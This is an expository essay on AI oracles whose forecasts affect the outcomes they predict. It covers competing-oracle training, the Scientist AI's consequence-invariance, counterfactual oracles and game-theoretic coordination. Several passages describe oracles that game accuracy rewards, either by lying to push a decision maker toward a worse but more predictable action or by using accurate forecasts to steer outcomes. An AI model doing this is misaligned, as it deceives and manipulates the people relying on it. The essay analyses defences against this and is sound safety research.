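Hudson applies this to conditional forecasts, one for each action a decision maker might take. Suppose action A has a 50% chance of a good result and action B a 25% chance. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so less negative scores are better. A single honest oracle leads the decision maker to choose A and scores −0.69 on average. If it falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses B, the worse action, and the oracle's average score improves to −0.56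 because B's result is easier to predict.

If a second oracle answers honestly and the decision maker believes the more favorable forecast for each action, the decision maker chooses A despite the lie, and the lying oracle scores 0.22 less than the honest one. Hudson proves that with two or more oracles, in every equilibrium (where no oracle can gain by changing its answer alone), the decision maker takes the best action and every oracle is honest about that action. The proof assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision, and the same training removed manipulation that models had already learned.

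### Learning from a fixed record

The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues avoids training on the results of its own answers. Its predictor, *Q*, learns from a fixed dataset *D*, and its target is the Bayesian posterior. This is what remains of a broad initial set of beliefs, the prior *P*₀, after updating on the data:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

Here *y* is the statement in question and *x* is the context. The training objective is zero when *Q* matches this posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so the effects of an answer don't change it. If developers later observe what an answer led to, they can include that observation in a larger dataset for a new training run, but they can't use it to grade the current predictor.

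To let the predictor forecast how people will react, the design treats each released answer as an intervention, an action that changes the future but is no evidence about the past. Suppose a well-informed oracle announces a 90% chance of a run on a bank. An outsider may conclude that the bank's accounts are in bad shape. The predictor should not draw this conclusion when it considers giving that answer itself, because the answer would not change the accounts. In symbols, the predictor estimates

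*Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)),

where "do" marks an intervention, and the training must not use these estimated effects to adjust the predictor's answers.

For each *q*, this expression gives the value of the reaction function *f*(*q*). The predictor can also estimate what would happen if the system released no answer, so it could give the counterfactual oracle's forecast without anyone erasing answers. It would have to infer people's reactions from similar past cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small experiments with self-affecting forecasts to the data. Only the released answer is followed by an outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how best to estimate reactions to answers that nobody has ever given.

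Treating answers as interventions also gives the predictor a single correct target even when there are several self-consistent forecasts, because the released answer is one more thing it is uncertain about. For example, if it thought the town was equally likely to hear 0 or 100, it would expect 50 joiners on average. But 50 would be a poor answer to publish, because it is below 60 and might lead everyone to stay home. The scaffold, the separate code that controls what the system releases, therefore has to look for a self-consistent answer and choose one if there are several.

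Earlier work on the Scientist AI relied more on counterfactual questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists restricting the system to such questions as one way to reduce the risk that it influences the world. The system would predict what happens in a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect. Heitzig attributes the advice to ask only counterfactual questions to two other papers, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) and a 2026 report by Fornasiere and colleagues. The 2024 paper also proves upper bounds on the probability of harm, which a system could use to block risky actions. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues allows both counterfactual questions and questions about what will happen once people have read the answer.

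### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the future. Suppose companies A and B will compete for a contract, and nothing in the prior or the past distinguishes them. If we swap their names in every possible future, a predictor without a stake should swap its answers too. It should give both companies the same chance of winning and expect an announcement that favors A to help A exactly as much as one that favors B would help B.

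In general, let σ be a reversible reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such σ and every question, provided the reshuffled question is also one that it can answer. A training objective *J* is consequence-invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*), where σ*Q* is the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer its reshuffled version. A training process is consequence-invariant if reshuffling the predictor before and after a training step leaves the probability of that step unchanged.

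The Bayesian posterior has this property, and the proof is short. By definition,

*P*(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *P*₀(σ*y* and σ*x* and *D*) / *P*₀(σ*x* and *D*).

The data are from the past, so σ leaves *D* unchanged, and we can replace *D* with σ*D*. Since σ preserves every prior probability, we can then remove σ throughout, which leaves *P*(*y* | *x*).

Training that rewards a predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes should violate the definition of consequence invariance. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective scores one higher because releasing its answers helps company A win. If we swap the companies, the ranking should reverse, but a consequence-invariant objective would have to keep it the same. Bengio and colleagues present this as an argument, not a full proof.

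They require only the training, not the predictor itself, to be consequence-invariant, because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors and almost certainly fail the test. They acknowledge that even this is a strong requirement and hard to check from a system's behavior. In one construction they suggest, the predictor learns to explain the past and then uses those explanations to predict the future. A stop-gradient, used in a new place, prevents errors about the future from changing the explanations. They have not yet analyzed whether this construction satisfies the formal definition.

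### A random walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The probability of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, except that forecasts below 1/4 count as 1/4 and forecasts above 3/4 count as 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent.

An oracle that got credit for its influence would announce 1/4 or 3/4, which both have an expected Brier score of 0.8125, compared with 0.75 for 1/2. With a stop-gradient, training would not correct any forecast in the range, so the forecast would stay wherever it started.

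Accurate forecasts can also move the marker to a chosen place. Suppose the oracle announces 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The marker moves toward 10 at an average of half a step per turn, so it arrives after about 20 turns and then stays nearby. Each forecast is correct, so someone who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Consequence-invariance rules this out if the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely. There is then a reshuffling that reflects the whole future in a mirror. It reverses the random numbers behind the steps and replaces each announced forecast *q* with 1 − *q*, so left becomes right. A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

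*Q*(right | position *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | position −*z*).

The forecasts at 5 and −5 must therefore add up to 1. An oracle that steers toward 10 fails the test because it announces 3/4 at both positions, which adds up to 1.5.

An oracle that steers the marker toward 0 by announcing 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5 satisfies the mirror symmetry, so the symmetry would offer no protection if keeping the marker near 0 were harmful. An oracle that pushes the marker away from 0 by announcing 3/4 at 5 and 1/4 at −5 also satisfies it. The marker then runs off to the left or right with equal probability, and every forecast except the one at 0 has the best available Brier score. The mirror symmetry therefore rules out a preference for one side, but not for predictable outcomes. Other symmetries could rule out more. Bengio and colleagues expect the protection to grow with the number of symmetries that the predictor's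 questions can express, but they do not analyze how many there would be in practice.

The result also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior assigned probability 1 to the announced forecasts being the ones that steer toward 10. The honest prediction at 5 would then be a 3/4 chance of a step to the right, because announcing 3/4 makes that the true chance. The oracle would count as consequence-invariant even though it steers. The mirror would no longer be an allowed reshuffling, because it doesn't preserve this prior. Bengio and colleagues point out that any definition the Bayesian posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They assume a neutral prior and set aside the possibility that someone designs the prior or selects the data to steer the world.

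In a variant of the example, the marker moves around a circle, and a random draw shifts its starting point after the oracle's release. All positions are then interchangeable under any prior over the forecasts. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give the same forecast at every position, so it cannot drive the marker to a particular spot. It could still push the marker steadily around the circle without breaking this symmetry.

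### What Bengio and colleagues prove, and what they assume

Their main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a limit even though a filter withholds answers that it predicts will be harmful. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training error. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

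The theorem does not give values for *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a system that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the errors might not be independent, since a single flaw could cause many of them. The argument that *C* is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which does not directly favor dangerous predictors but could accidentally favor some feature they share. Experiments could show that a claimed value of *R* is too low but could not prove that *R* is small enough.

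The design also assumes that the predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask, and that a neutral prior and suitable data are available. It needs a component that separates established facts from statements that someone has merely made, but that component exists only as a list of requirements. The theorem concerns a single predictor, so it doesn't cover several systems that influence one another.

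The argument about rare, coordinated errors mostly does not apply to self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank-run example, a forecast of 0.9 contains no error, and even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would assign a run a probability of 0.9 if that forecast were announced. Preventing the run therefore depends on the filter and the scaffold.

The table compares the designs by the three meanings of "removing self-fulfilment".

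| Design | Stops answers from affecting the world? | Removes the incentive to exploit the effect? | Predicts something that doesn't depend on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy on answers people read | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual oracle | Only for erased answers | Yes, if it considers one question at a time | Yes |
| Stop-gradient training | No | Yes, unless selection between models restores it | No |
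| Competing oracles with conditional forecasts | No | Yes, in equilibrium | Yes, for each possible action |
| Scientist AI predictor | No | Yes, if the assumptions about training hold | Only when the question assumes that no answer is released |

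## What useful coordination can a self-fulfilling forecast provide?

The designers of these oracles treat a forecast's influence as something to counteract. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of research on performative prediction, contrasts this "mitigation view" with an "appraisal view", which holds that influence can be good. Both terms come from Khosrowi, who finds neither view satisfactory because mitigation may give up benefits and appraisal may let people's values shape a model in ways that make it less credible.

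The benefits are easiest to see in coordination games like the town's project, where everyone does well if everyone joins but nobody wants to join alone.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes informal experiments on how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. He asked people to imagine meeting someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Heads is no better than tails, but people expected others to say it.

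Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning an option that each person expects the others to expect them to choose. A focal point has to stand out, and it helps if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads all picked different ones.

An outsider can also create a focal point. In another of Schelling's problems, one person has lost $16 and another has found it. Each must write down a claim without talking to the other, and they lose everything if the claims total more than $16. The finder has been demanding half. A respected mediator then suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and leaves. All 15 people who played either role followed the suggestion, although the mediator had no power to enforce it. Schelling compares this to a bystander who starts directing cars in a traffic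 jam. Drivers obey because even those who wait longest do better than they would in the jam.

These samples were small, and Schelling called them unscientific, but they suggest that people will follow a public statement simply because they expect others to.

### Advice that people have reason to follow

A forecast can work like the mediator's suggestion, but only if it describes a stable outcome. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that people can all believe a prediction of everyone's behavior, and rationally fulfill it, only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. In the town, 100 joiners is an equilibrium because anyone who stayed home would forgo a gain of 2. A turnout of exactly 60 is not, because the other 40 residents would each gain 2 by joining.

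Residents don't have to trust the forecast completely. If *q* is the probability that the project works, joining is worth 3*q* − 1 on average, which is positive when *q* is more than one third. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* lists reasons why people find a prediction credible, and several have little to do with evidence, such as other people relying on it. Unlike with a weather forecast, other residents' reliance on this forecast is a good reason to believe that 100 of them will join.

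Robert Aumann developed a more general theory of such advice in 1974. A mediator draws a list of suggested actions at random, with known probabilities, and tells each player what to do. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls the arrangement a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In symbols, every player *i* must satisfy

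𝔼(*h*<sub>i</sub>(*f*)) ≥ 𝔼(*h*<sub>i</sub>(*f*<sub>−i</sub>, *g*<sub>i</sub>)),

where *f* is the list of suggestions, *f*<sub>−i</sub> is the part of it addressed to the other players, and *h*<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s payoff. The rule *g*<sub>i</sub> is any other way of responding to the suggestion that player *i* receives.

Announcing "100 will join" in effect suggests that every resident join. If the others follow the suggestion, a resident gains 2 by following it and 0 by not, so the announcement meets Aumann's condition. But "nobody will join" also meets it, since a resident who joined alone would lose 1.

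Public advice can help even if it is arbitrary. Myerson describes two strangers who could each claim the same object. If only one claims it, that person gains 9, but if both do, they each lose 1. With nothing to tell them apart, each claims with a probability of 90%, and they gain nothing on average. Myerson mentions divination as one way societies have settled such questions. If a public ritual names each stranger half the time, using no information about the object or who deserves it, the named one claims the object, the other defers, and each gains 4.5 on average.

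Private advice can do more than a published forecast. Aumann gives an example based on the game of chicken, which we can picture as two drivers approaching a narrow bridge. The drivers' payoffs are as follows:

| | The other driver yields | The other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 6 | 2 |
| You go | 7 | 0 |

Without advice, the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike gives each an average of 4⅔. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. The mediator then privately tells each driver to yield or go. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so obeying is worth 4 on average and disobeying 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. If the mediator announced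 publicly that both would yield, each would go instead.

No forecast, public or private, can make people act against their interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, so neither would act on a prediction that both will cooperate. The town would have a similar problem if a successful project paid 3 to every resident, even those who stayed home. A forecast of 100 joiners would then not come true, because each resident could avoid the cost of joining and still get the 3. A forecast that named exactly 60 residents as joiners could still come true, because the project would fail if any of them dropped out.

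A later game can make cooperation stable, however. Myerson considers two people who play a prisoner's dilemma and then a coordination game. A player who is selfish in the first game gains 2 but loses 3 in the second if the selfishness destroys their friendship. A forecast that they will be friendly in both games can therefore come true.

Aumann also proved that players' choices will form a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator, if the players start with the same beliefs and it is common knowledge that each maximizes their expected payoff. But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and in the town, one possibility is that everyone stays home.

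### Money that is worth something because people expect it to be

An economic model suggests that a whole society can benefit from an outcome that lasts only because people believe in it. In *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, Samuelson (1958) imagined a world where goods can't be stored, so people can't save for old age. Suppose each person has 3 units of food when young and 1 when old, and their well-being is the sum of the natural logarithms of the amounts they eat in each period. Without money, each person's well-being is ln 3 + ln 1, or about 1.10.

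The young would like to give up a unit of food now and get one back when they are old, but the old people who could use it today won't be alive to repay them. Suppose each old person has a paper note with no use of its own. If the young expect the next generation to accept notes, they will give a unit of food for a note and later exchange the note for another unit. Everyone then eats 2 units in each period, and their well-being rises to 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The first old generation also gains, because it gets food for its notes.

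We can write this as a reaction function. Suppose a trusted oracle announces that a note will be worth *p* units of food in the next period. With one note for each young person, the value of a note today works out as

*v* = 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0 and 1.

A series of changing forecasts can also come true. For example, notes could be worth 0.9, then 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, with each generation paying less for them because it correctly expects them to lose value. Infinitely many such series exist, and in all of them the notes' value falls toward zero. An oracle judged only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the steady value of 1.

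Moneyness' *The Social Contrivance of Money... a bit contrived?* (2012), a blog post about Samuelson's model, argues that he never explains how people would come to agree on accepting the notes. Young people have to trust that a generation not yet born will accept their notes, and creating that trust might take a great deal of enforcement or storytelling. The post argues that it is cheaper to use gold, or notes backed by a central bank's assets, and that modern central bank money is the second kind. If so, the model doesn't describe the money we use, but it still shows that an outcome can be better for everyone even though only expectation supports it.

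### Would McCallum's criterion exclude this outcome?

Economists often work with models that allow several self-consistent outcomes. McCallum's *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (1981) proposed a way to select the outcome without "bubble" or "bootstrap" effects, which occur only because people arbitrarily expect them. His *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models* (1999) sets out the method in more detail.

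State variables are the outside conditions and past values that determine what happens now. The criterion keeps only the solution that depends on as few of them as possible. If economists can drop a variable and still find a solution for every permitted version of the model, the criterion excludes that variable. This rules out sunspots, which in economics are random events that affect outcomes only because people believe they do.

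In one of McCallum's examples, the money supply grows at a constant rate, and people hold less money when they expect higher inflation. If the growth rate is 2% per period and there are no random changes in the demand for money, the criterion selects steady inflation of 2%. If people are also as sensitive to inflation as McCallum assumes in his graphs, there is another solution in which the gap between inflation and 2% grows by a quarter each period. Inflation of 3% would then be followed by 3.25%, 3.56% and 3.95%. The criterion rules out this path because past inflation matters only because people expect it to.

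McCallum intended the criterion to give researchers a single path to study when they want to set bubbles aside, and to provide a testable hypothesis that real markets are generally free of bubbles. He did not intend it to identify the best outcome for people. He criticizes a rival rule, which selects the path with the least variance, partly because nobody in the model has any reason to bring that path about, though an oracle rewarded for accuracy might have one.

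Some economists doubt that McCallum's method always works. *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* argues that the method closely resembles the usual requirement that a solution be stable, and that it also fails when this requirement does not leave a single bounded solution. McCallum replies that his solution is unique by construction.

The criterion's purpose suggests that it would exclude Samuelson's money, because people value the notes only if they expect others to value them. A commentary at Econlib calls this kind of money a bubble, though one we should welcome.

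The formal definition gives a less clear answer. McCallum defines the criterion for linear models, but the equation for the value of a note is not linear. If we approximate it with a straight line near 1, the criterion selects a steady value of 1 and rejects the paths on which notes gradually lose their value. Near 0, the same method selects worthless notes. Someone therefore has to choose between the two steady outcomes before applying the criterion. One could argue that worthless money is the simpler solution, because the number of notes then makes no difference.

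Another test McCallum discusses, developed by Evans, favors the solution in which notes have value. A solution passes if people who keep revising their expectations would arrive at it. If they start by expecting a note to be worth 0.5, its value is 0.75. Expecting 0.75 makes it 0.9, expecting 0.9 makes it about 0.96, and with further revisions the value approaches 1. McCallum is not convinced that this process describes how people behave.

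The criterion doesn't help in the town, because neither 0 nor 100 depends on a past value or an irrelevant event. We also can't choose between them by rejecting outcomes that rest on expectations, since residents who stay home do so only because they expect the others to.

### Do people follow such advice?

Experiments give the cleanest evidence because researchers can control the advice and the payoffs. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews several. In one, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that participants playing a version of chicken followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. The town's project would work if 75 residents followed the advice to join, but not if only 53 did. This comparison is only suggestive because the experimental games had two players.

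In a 2017 experiment, more people coordinated when the advice named an action than when it used a code. In a 2018 experiment, people were less likely to follow advice that benefited one player much more than the other.

People may also be reluctant to depend on each other. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta offered pairs of participants a scheme that would choose both players' actions, but only if both agreed to it before learning what it would choose. Both players agreed in fewer than 10% of pairs. About 70% of participants accepted a similar lottery when it didn't depend on anyone else. If they had accepted the scheme at the same rate, about half of the pairs would have agreed to it.

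It is much harder to tell what an announcement achieved outside the laboratory. After the Second World War, French governments practised indicative planning, publishing national plans with forecasts for the main industries, which officials drew up with business leaders and trade unions. Part of the idea was that if firms expected the rest of the economy to grow, they would invest enough to make it grow. The French economy grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. But West Germany grew slightly faster without this kind of planning, and the French state also owned large companies and steered bank lending. The forecasts may have helped, but the growth figures don't show that they did.

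The semiconductor industry is a more promising example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps of the technology that future chips would need. A chipmaker couldn't use a new process until suppliers had developed the equipment and materials for it, so each company had a reason to meet the schedule if it expected the others to.

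Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and one of its server chips from 2016 had about 7.2 billion, an average of one doubling every 25 months. Two decades of that growth came before the first roadmap, but Moore's prediction may already have been coordinating the industry, so those years don't show how fast progress would have been without a forecast. Engineers also had to solve the physical problems, whatever the roadmaps predicted.

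### Forecasts and promises

The European Central Bank's 2012 announcement had a faster and more visible effect. Investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, so they demanded high interest rates, which made the countries' debts harder to repay. On July 26, the bank's president, Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September it set out a program to buy unlimited amounts of certain government bonds of countries that accepted its conditions. The bank bought no bonds under the program over the next decade, but the interest rate on ten-year Spanish bonds fell from over 7.5% in late July to about 5.3% at the end of the year.

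This is good evidence that an announcement can move a market from a bad outcome toward a better one. But the announcement was a promise, and investors believed it because the bank could create as many euros as it needed. An oracle that only predicted lower interest rates would not have had that power. European governments had also agreed on other measures that summer, which may explain part of the fall.

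A forecast changes only what people expect, whereas a credible promise also changes what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose a wealthy donor promises that if the town's project fails, she will pay 1.1 to every resident who joined. Someone who joins gains 0.1 if the project fails and 2 if it works, so joining is the best choice whatever the others do. Everyone joins, the project works, and the donor pays nothing. The promise rules out the bad outcome, while a forecast of 100 joiners leaves it possible. But an oracle can make its forecast without any money, provided that people trust it.

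Schelling gives an example that falls between the two. Most people in a community may want to do everything an hour earlier in summer, but they can't organize this until the law changes the clocks. Everyone then refers to the new hour and keeps opening shops and starting work at the usual time on the clock, so the law doesn't have to force anyone to get up earlier.

### When people follow a public signal too closely

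*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) makes the best-known argument that public announcements can do harm. In its model, each person wants to choose an action that fits the true state of the world but also matches what others do. Each person sees a private signal and a public signal that everyone shares. Because people know that others have seen the public signal, it helps them predict what others will do, and they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

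Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private one, and *r* the weight that people put on matching others. Precision here means one divided by the variance of a signal's error. Someone who wanted only to be accurate would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In the model, people give it

α / (α + β(1 − *r*)).

Suppose *r* is 3/4 and the public signal is one eighth as precise as a private one. Its precision justifies a weight of 1/9, but people give it 1/3. If each private signal has an average squared error of 1, people's actions would have the same error without the public signal. With it, their error rises to 1.33. Private errors mostly cancel out across the population, but an error in the public signal pushes everyone in the same direction.

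Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that openness helps in most cases in the model. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if α is less than β(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1). Since (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1) is never more than 1/8, this can happen only when the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones. A public signal is always better than none if it is at least as precise as the private ones, and in the example above it only has to be half as precise.

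A second reply is that coordination can benefit society as a whole. In Morris and Shin's model, matching others benefits only the individuals who do it, as when investors compete to guess what other investors will buy. But Angeletos and Pavan found in 2004 that more precise public information makes people better off in economies where one person's investment makes other people's more productive. The town is closer to this case, since the residents gain only if enough of them act together.

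These replies are reassuring if the oracle knows much more than the people who consult it, but less so if those people overestimate its accuracy. They would then give it too much weight even if they didn't want to match each other.

### Bank runs

The mechanism that makes "100 will join" a useful forecast can also ruin a sound bank. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account. A bank promises depositors their money at any time but invests it in loans that take time to pay off. Suppose 100 people each deposit 1, and the bank's loans will be worth 150 if it waits but only 60 if it sells them today. If everyone else waits, a depositor gets 1.5 by waiting and only 1 by withdrawing early. But if everyone else rushes to withdraw, the bank can pay only the first 60 people in line, and anyone who waits gets nothing.

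Waiting and running are therefore both equilibria. A trusted forecast of a run gives each depositor good reason to run, just as a forecast that everyone will join the project gives people good reason to join. The run leaves the depositors with 60 in total, although a forecast of calm would also have come true and left them with 150.

Real bank runs usually involve some bad news, so it is hard to know how much expectations alone contribute to them. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock had been struggling for weeks to borrow in the financial markets when, on September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The support was meant to keep the bank open, but the next day depositors lined up outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The lines continued even though the financial regulator said the bank was solvent. They disappeared only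 after September 17, when the government promised to guarantee the deposits.

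## What does an oracle without influence give up, and what does it keep?

An oracle that gets no credit for its influence has no reason to start a bank run, but it also has no reason to help a town complete a shared project. We can illustrate this loss by adding up what the town's residents gain and lose under different forecasts. The numbers are invented, so they show how the loss arises but not how large it usually is.

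Without a forecast, 30 residents join, the project fails, and they lose 30 in total. Now suppose the newspaper prints the counterfactual oracle's answer, 30, and everyone takes it as a forecast of the actual turnout.

| What the residents read | How many join | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −30 |
| "30 will join" | 0 | 0 |
| "100 will join" | 100 | +200 |

The oracle's answer prevents a small loss by saving 30 people from paying for a project that was going to fail. But a forecast of 100 would have come true and produced a much larger gain, leaving the residents 200 better off.

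If 75 residents would instead join without a forecast, they would gain 150. Printing "75" persuades the other 25 to join, which raises the total to 200, the most any forecast can achieve. In this town, publishing the baseline pushes people further in the direction they were already going, but it can't turn a failure into a success.

The number of readers matters too. A resident who asks the oracle privately and tells nobody can change the turnout by only one person. The answer of 30 is then almost exactly right, and she can use it to avoid wasting her money.

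### The wrong-world objection

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer is deleted, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false. They knew this even when they asked, since they planned to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a world in which they never read it rather than the one they are in.

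With random erasure, people who ask a question can't be sure they will see the answer, and anyone who reads it knows that the erasure event *E* did not occur. The oracle reports 𝔼(*F* | *E*), but its readers want the expected value of *F* given that they have read the report. As Heitzig stresses, people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence them, and an oracle that leaves out this influence can't tell them what will happen after they read its answer.

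The objection applies only to one kind of counterfactual question. Heitzig cites *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) for this kind, but Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer *q*, for different values of *q*. The replies give the reaction function, so they describe worlds in which people read the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor risks systematic error if it ignores its own effects, though they say that getting accurate answers to their hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

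The objection also doesn't apply to questions whose answers make no difference to the outcome, such as whether a bridge can carry a certain load. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read, the best questions either have an outcome that doesn't depend on the answer or are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer if the oracle stays silent is still the best after it has spoken. In their company experiment, for example, the forecasts were wrong about profits once people had read them but still ranked the companies correctly.

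Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it. "Will the town's project succeed?" is one such question. They therefore advise against asking the questions for which a self-fulfilling forecast can be most valuable.

### Forecasts that people want to prove wrong

A baseline can be more useful than an accurate forecast for planning how to prevent something. Holtman points out that if we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to defeat themselves. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of models that predict which patients will soon return to the hospital. A high-risk prediction can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

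Hudson's intensive care example shows that a less accurate forecast can be more useful. A forecast risk of death over 70% triggers care that cuts the actual risk from 90% to 20%. If the hospital would withhold this care without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle announces 90%. The hospital then provides the care, which makes the forecast 70 percentage points too high. A forecast of 70% would get the best expected Brier score, but it would save fewer lives because it wouldn't trigger the care.

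We can't fix the inaccuracy by asking for a self-consistent forecast, because none exists here. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code that controls the system's answers can choose the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent. In this hospital, that forecast is 70%, which is 20 points below the resulting risk of 90%. Any forecast over 70% is more than 50 points too high. Used alone, this rule would therefore leave the patient without the extra care, although Bengio and colleagues also want a filter to block answers that it predicts will cause harm.

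An answer can therefore influence people and benefit them even if it doesn't predict what they will do. This weakens Heitzig's argument that people consult oracles in order to be influenced. However, a baseline can do harm if people act in line with it. Fybish and Susnjak describe how models that estimate a patient's chance of dying can lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying if nobody reads a forecast, and doctors stop treatment whenever the forecast is over 50%. A counterfactual oracle would announce 60%, the doctors would stop treatment, and the patient would almost certainly die. The forecast would have helped cause the death, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause it.

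### A design for the worst case

Armstrong and O'Rourke could reply that they were trying to solve a different problem. They assumed a hostile oracle of unlimited intelligence because a design that is safe under those conditions should also be safe under easier ones. An oracle that is right about many questions and misleading about some is better than a system that is safe only because it never says anything useful. Everitt and colleagues point out that people can still ask the oracle questions whose answers depend on how events turn out.

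If the town's oracle were hostile and could choose between 0 and 100, it would choose whichever served its own goals. It would be reasonable to give up a gain of 200 to avoid this, especially if the same system answered questions about banks and elections. Hudson and Treutlein add that if we want an oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity, we have to give it the right values, which is the problem oracles were meant to avoid.

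Heitzig also wants to prevent the oracle from choosing. The disagreement is over whether this requires giving up forecasts that are still right after people read them. The case for giving them up is weaker for an ordinary statistical model with no goals than for a system that might be far more capable than its users.

### A start-up with three self-consistent forecasts

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.4. If it announces *p*, the chance is

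*f*(*p*) = *p* − (25/36)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)(3*p* + 1).

Heitzig chose this curve as an example and did not fit it to data. It gives the following results.

| Announced chance of success | Chance that results |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

When the counterfactual oracle announces 0.4, the chance of success falls to 0.31, so the answer is 9 percentage points too high. The founder would have been better off if the oracle had said nothing, but in the town, publishing the baseline was better than silence.

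Asking again makes things worse. Suppose the founder publishes the first answer and then asks what will happen if nobody reads the next one. The oracle correctly answers 0.31. If she keeps publishing each answer and asking again, and people respond only to the latest figure, the chance falls to 0.23, then 0.17, then 0.14, and eventually approaches 0.1, the worst of the three self-consistent forecasts. This happens even though each answer is right about the situation just before people read it and the oracle never gains from its influence.

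The forecast of 0.8 is a tipping point. Repeated updating from 0.79 leads down to 0.1, while updating from 0.81 leads up to 0.9. The founder's baseline is on the wrong side of this point.

Announcing 0.9 would give her a 90% chance of success, 50 percentage points higher than if the oracle stayed silent, and the forecast would be accurate. But we can't infer society's gain from hers, because the investors might otherwise have put their money into other companies.

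### Left or right

Sometimes several outcomes are equally good, and people only need to settle on one. Suppose the first drivers on an island have to choose between driving on the left and the right. Nobody cares which side it is as long as everyone chooses the same one, and beforehand the two are equally likely. If a trusted oracle predicted either side, everyone would drive on that side.

An oracle that may not favor either side can't make such an announcement. Let *p* be the announced probability that a driver will choose the left. If we swap the names of the two sides, the announcement becomes 1 − *p*. But the situation is the same after the swap, so an oracle that favors neither side has to give the same answer. Therefore *p* = 1 − *p*, and *p* must be 1/2.

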